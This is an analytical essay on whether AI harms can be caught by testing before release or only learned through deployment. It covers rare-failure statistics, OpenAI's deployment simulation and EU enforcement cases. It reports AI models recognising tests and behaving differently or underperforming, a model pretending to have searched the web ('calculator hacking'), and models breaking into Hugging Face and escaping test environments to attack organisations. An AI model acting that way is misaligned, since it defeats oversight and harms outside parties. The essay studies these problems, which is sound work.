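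The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts iterative deployment for present systems, with proper precautions, but rejects the claim that AI progress is continuous. He thinks several of OpenAI's own models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, brought abrupt changes. He expects the most dangerous change to come when safety methods stop working just as models become capable enough for that to matter. He also defends the limited release of GPT-2, because nobody knew what the model would do in the world and OpenAI could find out while it was still able to switch the model off. The fact that GPT-2 proved harmless doesn't show that the caution was a mistake.

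Thezvi has the stronger argument in this exchange, partly because "continuous" can describe several things. A model's average performance may rise smoothly while one of its abilities becomes good enough to be useful to a criminal. Progress can also be continuous but too fast for anyone to learn from one model before the next arrives.

### What the argument needs

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other risky technologies. They regarded trial and error as a necessary part of complex decisions, but found that it works badly when a trial exposes huge numbers of people, when its effects are irreversible, when evidence arrives late, or when there are too many possible sources of harm to monitor. Learning from deployment therefore requires early harms to be small, noticed, traceable to the system and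 reversible. For AI, the lesson must also still hold for the next model.

A developer can keep early harms small by starting with few users, though a popular chatbot soon has millions. Whether a harm is small also depends on whether it is measured against a whole society or from the position of the person harmed. A single death hardly changes a national total, and under Wildavsky's criterion of net benefit, many other people's gains could outweigh it.

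Harm from AI ought to be easier to notice than harm from chemicals. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence on lead and asbestos took longer. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can, subject to privacy rules, examine conversations the same day. But the harm often happens outside the conversation. If the employment service's chatbot gives a wrong deadline, the answer looks like any other until someone loses a benefit payment. The problem of numbers that Morone and Woodhouse described for the more than sixty thousand chemicals then in commercial use also applies to AI, because a general-purpose model has no fixed number of uses.

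Tracing a harm to its cause is harder still. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a search platform whose standard live test bundles so many changes together that nobody can attribute an effect to any one of them, which it calls "an industry reality". A chatbot's developer may likewise change the model, its instructions and its memory at about the same time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping versions of all these parts, which helps, but version records cannot establish why a person became delusional or lost a job. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that societies have managed risks better where they understood how the harm comes about, even if the technology was new. Researchers do not yet understand the psychological effects of chatbots that well.

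Whether a company can reverse a release depends heavily on how it releases the model. If it hosts the model, it can send an update to a small share of traffic and automatically restore the old version if a safety metric worsens. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends this practice. The company cannot do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone may keep a copy. For this reason, Thezvi thinks developers can responsibly be much more aggressive when they keep control of the model. Even then, withdrawing a model prevents further exposure but does not undo the harm it has already caused.

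The weakest of the five conditions is that lessons carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI itself says that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Learning from deployment can also introduce new faults. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that when users' choices about one model's output shape the training of the next, those choices act as a hidden reward that developers may struggle to understand or control. That reward could conflict with the model's safety training.

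Some lessons from deployment still apply to later models. Once a developer knows of a failure, it can add the case to its tests and check every later model for it. But the fact that a model did no serious harm is much weaker evidence about how a more capable successor will behave. Learning from deployment is therefore most convincing for frequent, visible and minor errors in a hosted product, and least convincing as a reason for confidence about abilities that no earlier model had.

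### Consent

Even where the learning works, the people it depends on may never have agreed to take part. In a recent experiment on Reddit, researchers secretly placed AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a forum for debating opinions. The accounts posed as people, some with invented professions or histories of trauma. The researchers stopped after moderators, users and the platform's administrators objected. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the accounts' comments, notes that companies already deploy persuasive AI across digital platforms. The study had to end partly because users had not consented, but companies seldom seek comparable consent for their products.

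One reply, that customers choose to use a chatbot and accept its terms, does not apply to people who are not customers, such as a jobseeker whose application a model ranks. Even a willing user cannot give informed consent to a danger the developer has not yet discovered.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel (2015) offers a better reply. He regards the introduction of any new technology as a social experiment, because unforeseen effects are likely however carefully people plan. He rejects individual consent as the test of whether such an experiment is acceptable, because nobody can identify everyone a technology may affect, and asking them all would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to society. He instead proposes sixteen conditions. Among them, those running the experiment must first exhaust other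 reasonable ways of learning about the risks, and then scale up deliberately. A democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment, and its subjects must be able to influence it and withdraw. Vulnerable people need extra protection or particular benefits, and anyone who suffers irreversible harm should receive compensation.

Van de Poel's framework answers the objection in principle, but few AI releases would meet its conditions. A legislature that passes a general law on AI has not approved a particular model's release to teenagers. The framework permits learning from deployment only after much of the work needed to prevent harm beforehand has been done.

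### Unequal gains and competition

Short mainly criticized Wildavsky for adding up benefits and harms without asking who received them. A developer gains revenue and knowledge from a release, but the errors it learns from may harm a stranger. Statements of principle also need to be read with attention to who benefits. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that Altman's principle of universal prosperity also justifies OpenAI's spending on computing power.

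Wildavsky replied that caution harms people too. In his letter he argued that paying extra for safer sources of energy hurts poor people most. Similarly, delaying a useful chatbot may hurt someone who cannot afford a lawyer more than someone who can. The reply is strong when the same people receive the benefits and run the risks, but much weaker when some people bear only the risk. A developer that expects to pay for harm to such people will have more reason to look for it.

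Competition also puts this learning at risk. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake that they worried would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors. AI developers face a similar temptation because stricter checks delay useful updates, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* acknowledges. Releases can also intensify competition. Thezvi argues that ChatGPT's main effect was to set off a surge of interest and spending, whatever it taught OpenAI about safety.

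Companies can answer that they do slow down. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reported one such decision in August 2026, but expressed doubt that the restraint would last under commercial pressure. That month, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners first and delaying others, though neither company was stopping. These decisions show that companies sometimes slow down despite competition. But each company still judges for itself when it has learned enough, and its rivals profit from any delay, which is a good reason for common rules on when a company may widen a release.

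### No second try

Learning from deployment fails when a harm is too severe to recover from. Altman gives the example of a highly capable model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. A developer cannot responsibly wait for an epidemic to find out whether its safeguards work.

OpenAI answers that gradual release makes such situations rarer, because weaker models give warning of what stronger ones will do. *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that the company would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. *How we think about safety and alignment* suggests that it might then test in secure settings, limit a model to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that the model develops. These measures are sensible, but they replace public trial and error with prevention when an error would matter most.

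The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to act even earlier, by defining which systems are too risky to develop at all, because thieves can steal a dangerous model even if its developer never releases it. Wildavsky would have asked how anyone could draw that line without forbidding everything that might conceivably go wrong. Morone and Woodhouse give more practical advice for dangers of this size. They advise regulators to assume the worst at first, build in protections to limit damage, and test actively to reduce uncertainty instead of waiting to learn from experience.

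## How much can testing before release reveal?

Testing before release can miss rare failures that will happen many times once a system is widely used. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 messages. If its developer tests 10,000 messages, drawn at random from the kind that users will send, the developer has only about a 9.5% chance of seeing the failure. (The chance that all 10,000 messages pass is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.905.) If users then send 100 million messages, the chatbot will give about 1,000 dangerous answers.

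Tests that find no failures show only that the failure rate is probably below some limit. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A rate just under that limit would mean nearly 30,000 failures in 100 million messages. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages, the developer would need about 300,000 tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

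Besides testing with random messages, developers use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A single dangerous answer may justify a fix, but red-teaming cannot replace a count of failures across random messages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that automated red-teaming concentrates on prompts that succeed, so it shows how a model fails but not how often. A fault that only a skilled attacker can trigger may look the same in the results as one that will reach thousands of ordinary users.

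### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and Tong's team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from each test. A test normally records only whether an answer was harmful. But a model generates its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal ninety-nine times and harmful instructions the hundredth. The team calls the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. Two queries that were both refused can have very different values of *p*, such as one in a million and one in a hundred, and the refusals alone don't show the developer that the second was far more likely to produce a harmful answer.

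The researchers wanted to predict how high *p* would be for the worst query in a much larger set. They first turned each *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

A higher score means a higher probability, and the double logarithm spreads out very small probabilities so that differences between them become visible. The researchers then borrowed from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set. They assumed that the highest scores follow a common pattern, called a Gumbel distribution. If so, and if one query in *n* scores above ψ, the relationship between the two is close to a straight line:

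log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended the line to larger values of *n*. Solving for the score gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, where *a* is negative. They then converted the score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries and sees no harmful answer. It then measures *p* for each query and finds that *p* is at least one in a million for the top 1% of queries and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%, which is the single worst query. Between those two points, −log *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Because the line is straight, ψ rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in *n*, so −log *p* falls by a third of its current value each time.

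| Number of queries | −log *p* for the worst query | Chance that this query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60, or 1.7% (forecast) |

The developer now has reason to expect that at least one of 100,000 such queries will produce the harmful answer about once in every sixty times it is tried. The developer can act on that forecast before anyone has seen the failure.

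To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and put them to several versions of Anthropic's Claude. In most experiments they measured the probability that Claude would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling millions of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query counts they tried, 72% did. The average error was a factor of about fifty (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts were badly wrong.

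A forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten is often good enough to distinguish a negligible danger from one that needs attention. The direction of the errors is also fairly reassuring, since the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler approach that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. It is less clear how well the fixed sentence represents harmful help in general, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. The forecasts were still reasonably accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a key ingredient or step.

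The team also found that the total risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, so a patient attacker does not need a clever prompt.

All these forecasts depend on the assumption that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of requests in the same proportions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may apply it in new settings. They also checked forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test set, because producing the billions of queries needed to check larger forecasts would cost too much.

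Later methods can estimate the probability of rare answers from fewer samples, but they still require an assumption about what people will ask. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one such method. Researchers create an unsafe version of a model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct mathematically for the difference between the two versions. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. An answer that rare would have only a 5% chance of appearing in 500 ordinary samples. However, each estimate applies to only one query. Eshra and colleagues cover a whole population of prompts with as few as 200 evaluations, but they generate that population artificially. They warn that their figures are for comparing models under fixed conditions and do not estimate rates in use.

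### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's solution is to reuse what people have already asked. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described a method with five steps:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
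2. The new model, still unreleased, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Another model grades the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

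The last step is the most valuable for anyone outside the company because, unlike most safety tests, it commits the developer to a number that can turn out to be wrong.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. For nine kinds of forbidden content, they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 (92%). The challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%), about the rate expected by chance.

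Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the older tests' six misses have the same cause. All three concern extremist content, for which the challenging prompts produced no unsafe answers from any model, so they could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Yet in real use, the rate of extremist content rose about eighteenfold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from roughly 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies, while the company's standard test stayed at zero.

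In a second comparison, the researchers tested a hypothesis they had registered in advance, that their simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour better than simply assuming each kind would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). Many rates had hardly changed, which made the simple assumption hard to beat.

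Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation was more accurate than the old figure in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and that these changes matter most for release decisions. This is a fair point, but a developer learns which rates have changed only after release, so it cannot know beforehand whether to trust the simulation or the old figure. The forecasts also benefited from some hindsight about method, because the team improved its simulation after GPT-5.4 had come out, though it fixed the new forecasts before looking at the results.

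The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the researchers observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. The previous model's rate was 11, so assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. Yet the method's best success involved the same fault, which first appeared two models earlier, with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that release, their audit found calculator hacking, so the method could have revealed it before release.

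A smaller error may matter more to users. The category "emotional reliance" covers replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The simulation forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, down from 12.6 for the previous model, but the observed rate was 32.1. A company that relied on this forecast would have expected a small decrease in one of the harms at issue in the lawsuits over chatbots, but the rate rose to about two and a half times the previous model's.

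Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated setting and the real product, including a different technical process for generating replies, rather than from changes in what users asked. The OpenAI team says it has since corrected that process, and estimates that a perfect copy of the real setting would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. The typical error was already modest, with half of the forecasts within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's shorter account of the work.

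Real use is harder to simulate for a model that acts as well as talks. A coding agent may edit files and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, then asked a third model to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. At first the simulated session passed as the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the project's files, past responses and similar material, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. This is encouraging, although coding leaves unusually complete records, and tasks such as booking travel or negotiating with people would be harder to simulate.

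### How rare is too rare?

Replaying conversations allows a developer to run far more tests, but they can still miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault just below that limit could occur almost 500 times in 100 million messages. A simulation of one million conversations has a 9.5% chance of including a fault that occurs once in ten million, the same chance that the developer with 10,000 tests had of seeing a one-in-100,000 failure.

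New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to detect than known ones because nobody has written a grader for them. Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 could rule out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. They assumed that the audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were no more than ten such kinds. The evidence that audits are this sensitive is thin, consisting mainly of one fairly common fault that the team found in retrospect.

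A developer therefore has to search deliberately for grave and very rare dangers. OpenAI presents simulation as a complement to red-teaming and other targeted tests. Simulation estimates how often ordinary use goes wrong, while a targeted test can show that a catastrophic answer is possible, which may be enough to justify holding a model back.

### Prevention that depends on past use

Deployment simulation is meant to catch problems before release, but it works only if the developer has records of an earlier deployment. OpenAI could test GPT-5.4 on realistic conversations because people had already held them with GPT-5.2. A company launching its first chatbot has no such records, and an outside auditor has to ask the developer for access or find a substitute.

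Williams and colleagues tried one substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting their conversations be published. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. That is accurate enough for an independent check on a developer's claims. But WildChat is itself a record of deployment, and it becomes less representative as people find new uses for chatbots.

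This dependence supports part of the case for learning by deployment, because each release supplies better test material for the next. But if old conversations can reveal a new model's faults, a company that already has millions of users has a weaker argument that it must release the model to find them. A regulator could reasonably require such a company to replay its records and publish the forecast before releasing a new model, though this requirement would make little sense for a newcomer without such records.

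Past use is least reliable as a guide when a new model can do something its predecessors could not. For example, nobody asked earlier chatbots to manage a bank account when they had no way to do it, so the old conversations contain no such requests to replay. Williams and colleagues say their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change of this kind. OpenAI's argument from continuous progress has the same weakness.

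### Models that recognise tests

The methods described so far also assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. If it recognises tests and behaves better during them, the results will understate how often it misbehaves in use. Running ten million tests instead of ten thousand will not correct this error, because every test has the same bias.

Models have become good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit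 on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. The scores are an upper limit only if the models answered honestly, and nobody has yet found a way to check that.

Conventional tests can be very easy for a model to recognise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. The model labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. This may be the strongest argument for deployment simulation, whose forecasts did not clearly beat the naive guess. A model that cannot tell the simulation from real use has little opportunity to behave differently in it.

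Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation seems depends partly on which company's model wrote the earlier replies, and the effect remained even after they regenerated the last nine messages. This should cause few problems for a company that replays conversations with its own models. An auditor who tests one company's model on another company's conversations needs to be more careful, and would do better to use conversations from the same model family.

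*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises two kinds of evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. First, models that spontaneously mention in their reasoning that they are being tested tend to refuse more requests and get inflated safety scores. This is only a correlation, since an obviously harmful request might prompt both the remark and the refusal. Second, the problem is hard to dismiss because other researchers have altered the internal signals by which a model represents being tested, and found that this changed how readily it complied with harmful requests.

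The error does not always make a model look safer. Li and colleagues point out that a model may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A developer therefore cannot correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness the researchers measured.

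The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder because models can recognise tests, and that testers could miss dangerous abilities. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Some of this gap would remain even if models never recognised tests.

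### Testing a model apart from its uses

Before a model can cause a job applicant to be rejected or a patient to get the wrong dose, someone has to build it into a product and someone else has to rely on that product. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that tests of a general-purpose model therefore miss where harm arises. They call this the "framing trap", a term from earlier work by Selbst and others for the mistake of leaving out the people and institutions around a technology.

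Wang and colleagues compare general-purpose models with AI built for one task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Someone testing a loan system knows what it is supposed to predict, can define the information it will receive, and can check its predictions against loans whose outcome is known. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that are little like what people do with the model. The model's behaviour may also change considerably when another company trains it further or gives it new instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that concrete harms become visible only when a model is considered together with its use. They criticise SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, for expecting developers to judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm, without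 considering how others would use it.

The argument fits the employment service's chatbot well. The damage from a wrong deadline depends on the benefit rules, the design of the website and whether the service accepts late claims, none of which OpenAI or any other developer could have tested. The argument fits dangerous knowledge less well, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can do so in every product that does not block it. Tests of the model alone have already influenced decisions about such dangers. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

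Wang and colleagues allow for such cases. They accept rules aimed at the technology itself when the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, when rules aimed at uses would be impractical, and when the benefits outweigh the harm. Their objection is therefore best read as a warning against treating a test of the model as a test of everything people will build with it.

### Which harms can tests reach?

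Of the five kinds of harm that appear only in use, rare failures are the easiest to detect before release. Replay can measure how often the more common ones occur, and forecasts from near misses can estimate the rates of rarer ones if the test queries resemble real ones. For failures too rare for either method, developers depend on targeted searches, which can show that a failure exists but not that none remains.

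Misuse by users who adapt their methods is much harder to anticipate. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not learn from the model's answers, and replaying attacks tests only what somebody already tried on an older model. Red-teamers can invent new attacks, but they have limited time and are far fewer than the users. Tests can therefore show that a model resists known methods, but they are little help in predicting how long it will resist once everyone can try.

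When harm builds up in one person over time, testing before release can more easily reveal a fault in the model than a change in the user. Replaying a conversation could have shown that a model's safeguards weaken in long exchanges, the fault OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued, because the replay includes everything up to the chosen message. But this method produces and grades only one new reply, so it cannot show whether someone becomes more dependent over the next month. Simulated users can continue a conversation for longer, but they have no job, family or sleep for it to disrupt. A supervised trial with volunteers could reveal more, but it would already expose people to the system.

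A developer mostly cannot test for effects that depend on how others integrate its model. OpenAI's main forecasts left out conversations from other companies' products, where many of these effects would occur. The company that builds the product can test for them more easily. Before launch, the employment service could run its finished chatbot on past enquiries from jobseekers and compare the answers with the official rules. This would avoid much of the framing trap for one product with a limited purpose, which is a good reason to place some testing duties on deployers. A model developer with thousands of business customers could not do the same for all of them.

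These methods cannot detect social effects that arise only when a model is widely used, because each method examines one reply, or at most one conversation, at a time. If most applicants for a job send letters written by the same model, employers may stop learning anything from the letters, even though a grader would find nothing wrong with any of them. Economists and sociologists can predict such changes and look for early signs in places where adoption is already high, but testing the model cannot confirm their predictions, because those predictions are about people.

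## What can preventive law do when a harm appears only after release?

Even good tests will miss some harms, so a preventive law needs a way to act on what people discover later. A regulator can issue an emergency order, and legislators can ban a practice. The European Commission can add to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses or have a model taken off the market. A court can grant an injunction ordering someone to stop an activity. These responses can take anywhere from days to years.

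A late response counts more heavily against prevention before release when nobody could have foreseen the harm, because no assessment would have caught it. If people did foresee the harm but nobody acted, the fault lies with those who should have carried out the prevention.

### An emergency order: Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Besides citing the leak, the Garante said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after publishing more information, letting people object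 to the use of their data for training and adding an age check.

The Garante could act this fast because the GDPR already applied, so nobody had to pass a law about chatbots first. The Garante could also issue a temporary order before finishing its investigation.

The slower part of the case failed in court. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, as Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court denied Italy's right to judge OpenAI, without finding the company innocent. In cross-border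 cases, the GDPR gives the lead to the authority in the country of a company's main establishment. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT but later opened one in Ireland.

The annulment came almost three years after the emergency order, which had long since served its purpose. But the court did not decide whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully. Other developers could have learned from a decision on that question what they had to do before release.

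Most of this was foreseeable. The particular software fault may have been hard to predict, but leaks are a standard subject of data protection assessments, and EU law required a legal basis for using personal data long before ChatGPT. A careful assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR would have raised the question before launch.

### A new prohibition: Grok and "nudification" apps

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress women, and some of the pictures showed children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January and the European Commission on 26 January, both under laws about online platforms. By the time the Commission opened its investigation, X had limited the feature to paying customers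 and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

None of the AI Act's existing bans covered the Grok images. For deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), the 2024 text mainly required disclosure that AI had made them, which is little help to someone whose fake nude picture is circulating. A bill to amend the Act was already under negotiation, and in May 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed to use it to ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* dates the signature to 8 July and publication to 24 July. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok images appeared. That is quick for EU legislation, and it would probably have taken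 longer if a suitable bill had not already been open.

The new text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers realistic images, video and audio, and requires consent that is explicit and specific to the material. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against creating such material, for example abuse detection. The ban therefore covers general image tools as well as apps sold for digitally undressing people, and makers of general tools must in effect build safeguards before release.

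Mantzarlis (2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*) found nine of the biggest nudification sites still online on the first day of the EU's ban. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the ten leading sites had over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU. Only one of the ten, a site governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline.

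One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the authorities were not fully prepared. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* invites comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines explaining the ban, so companies and national authorities had to start without final guidelines. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. Pressing app stores and search engines may achieve more than pursuing the sites one by one, because the large companies that run them have offices in Europe and a lot to lose.

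People had foreseen this harm for years. DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, became notorious in June 2019, more than seven years before the ban. EU legislators also knew of the problem, and in 2024 they passed a directive requiring member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027. They chose to punish people who shared the images but leave the tools on sale. Grok then brought the same abuse to a much larger public, which created the political pressure that had been missing.

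### Adding to the list of high-risk uses

Article 7 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission add to the list of high-risk uses without new legislation. A new entry must fall within one of the eight areas already listed, such as education, employment or law enforcement, and must be at least as risky as the existing entries. Among other factors, the Commission considers whether such systems have already caused harm, and it may rely on documented allegations. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend to six. The Commission must also review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, but only legislators can add a ban or a ninth area.

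The limit to eight areas could exclude some harms from general-purpose AI. The Commission could add a harmful new use in schools fairly easily. But a companion chatbot that deepens a lonely person's delusions would probably fit none of the areas, however much evidence accumulated, so covering it would require the same full legislative process as the nudification ban.

Nobody can yet measure how long it takes under this procedure for a harm to lead to a binding duty, because the duties for listed uses do not begin until 2 December 2027. Even if the Commission added a use now, providers of systems for that use would have almost a year before they had to comply.

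### Restricting or recalling a model

For general-purpose models, the Commission has had a more direct power since August 2026. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it may request a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", and it can fine a provider that ignores such a request. It may request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make promises the provider offers there binding.

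The first incidents to test these powers happened while developers were testing models, not after a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission's response went in small steps:

- On 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models.
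- On 11 September a Commission spokesman, quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, said publicly that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.
- By mid-October the AI Office had asked both companies about the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that it had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.
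- In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal proceedings might open that month or in January.

More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not ordered either company to change anything.

The Commission may not have the power to order a recall in this case. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission can argue that Article 55 obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks arising from development as well as from use. Even if that argument succeeds, the recall power was designed for products on the market, and a recall would not stop a company from running the model internally, which is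 where these attacks began.

The general danger was already known in 2024, when the preamble to the Act mentioned offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control. But nobody could have listed in advance the particular route the models would take out of the test environment or the organisations they would attack.

### Asking a court to stop development

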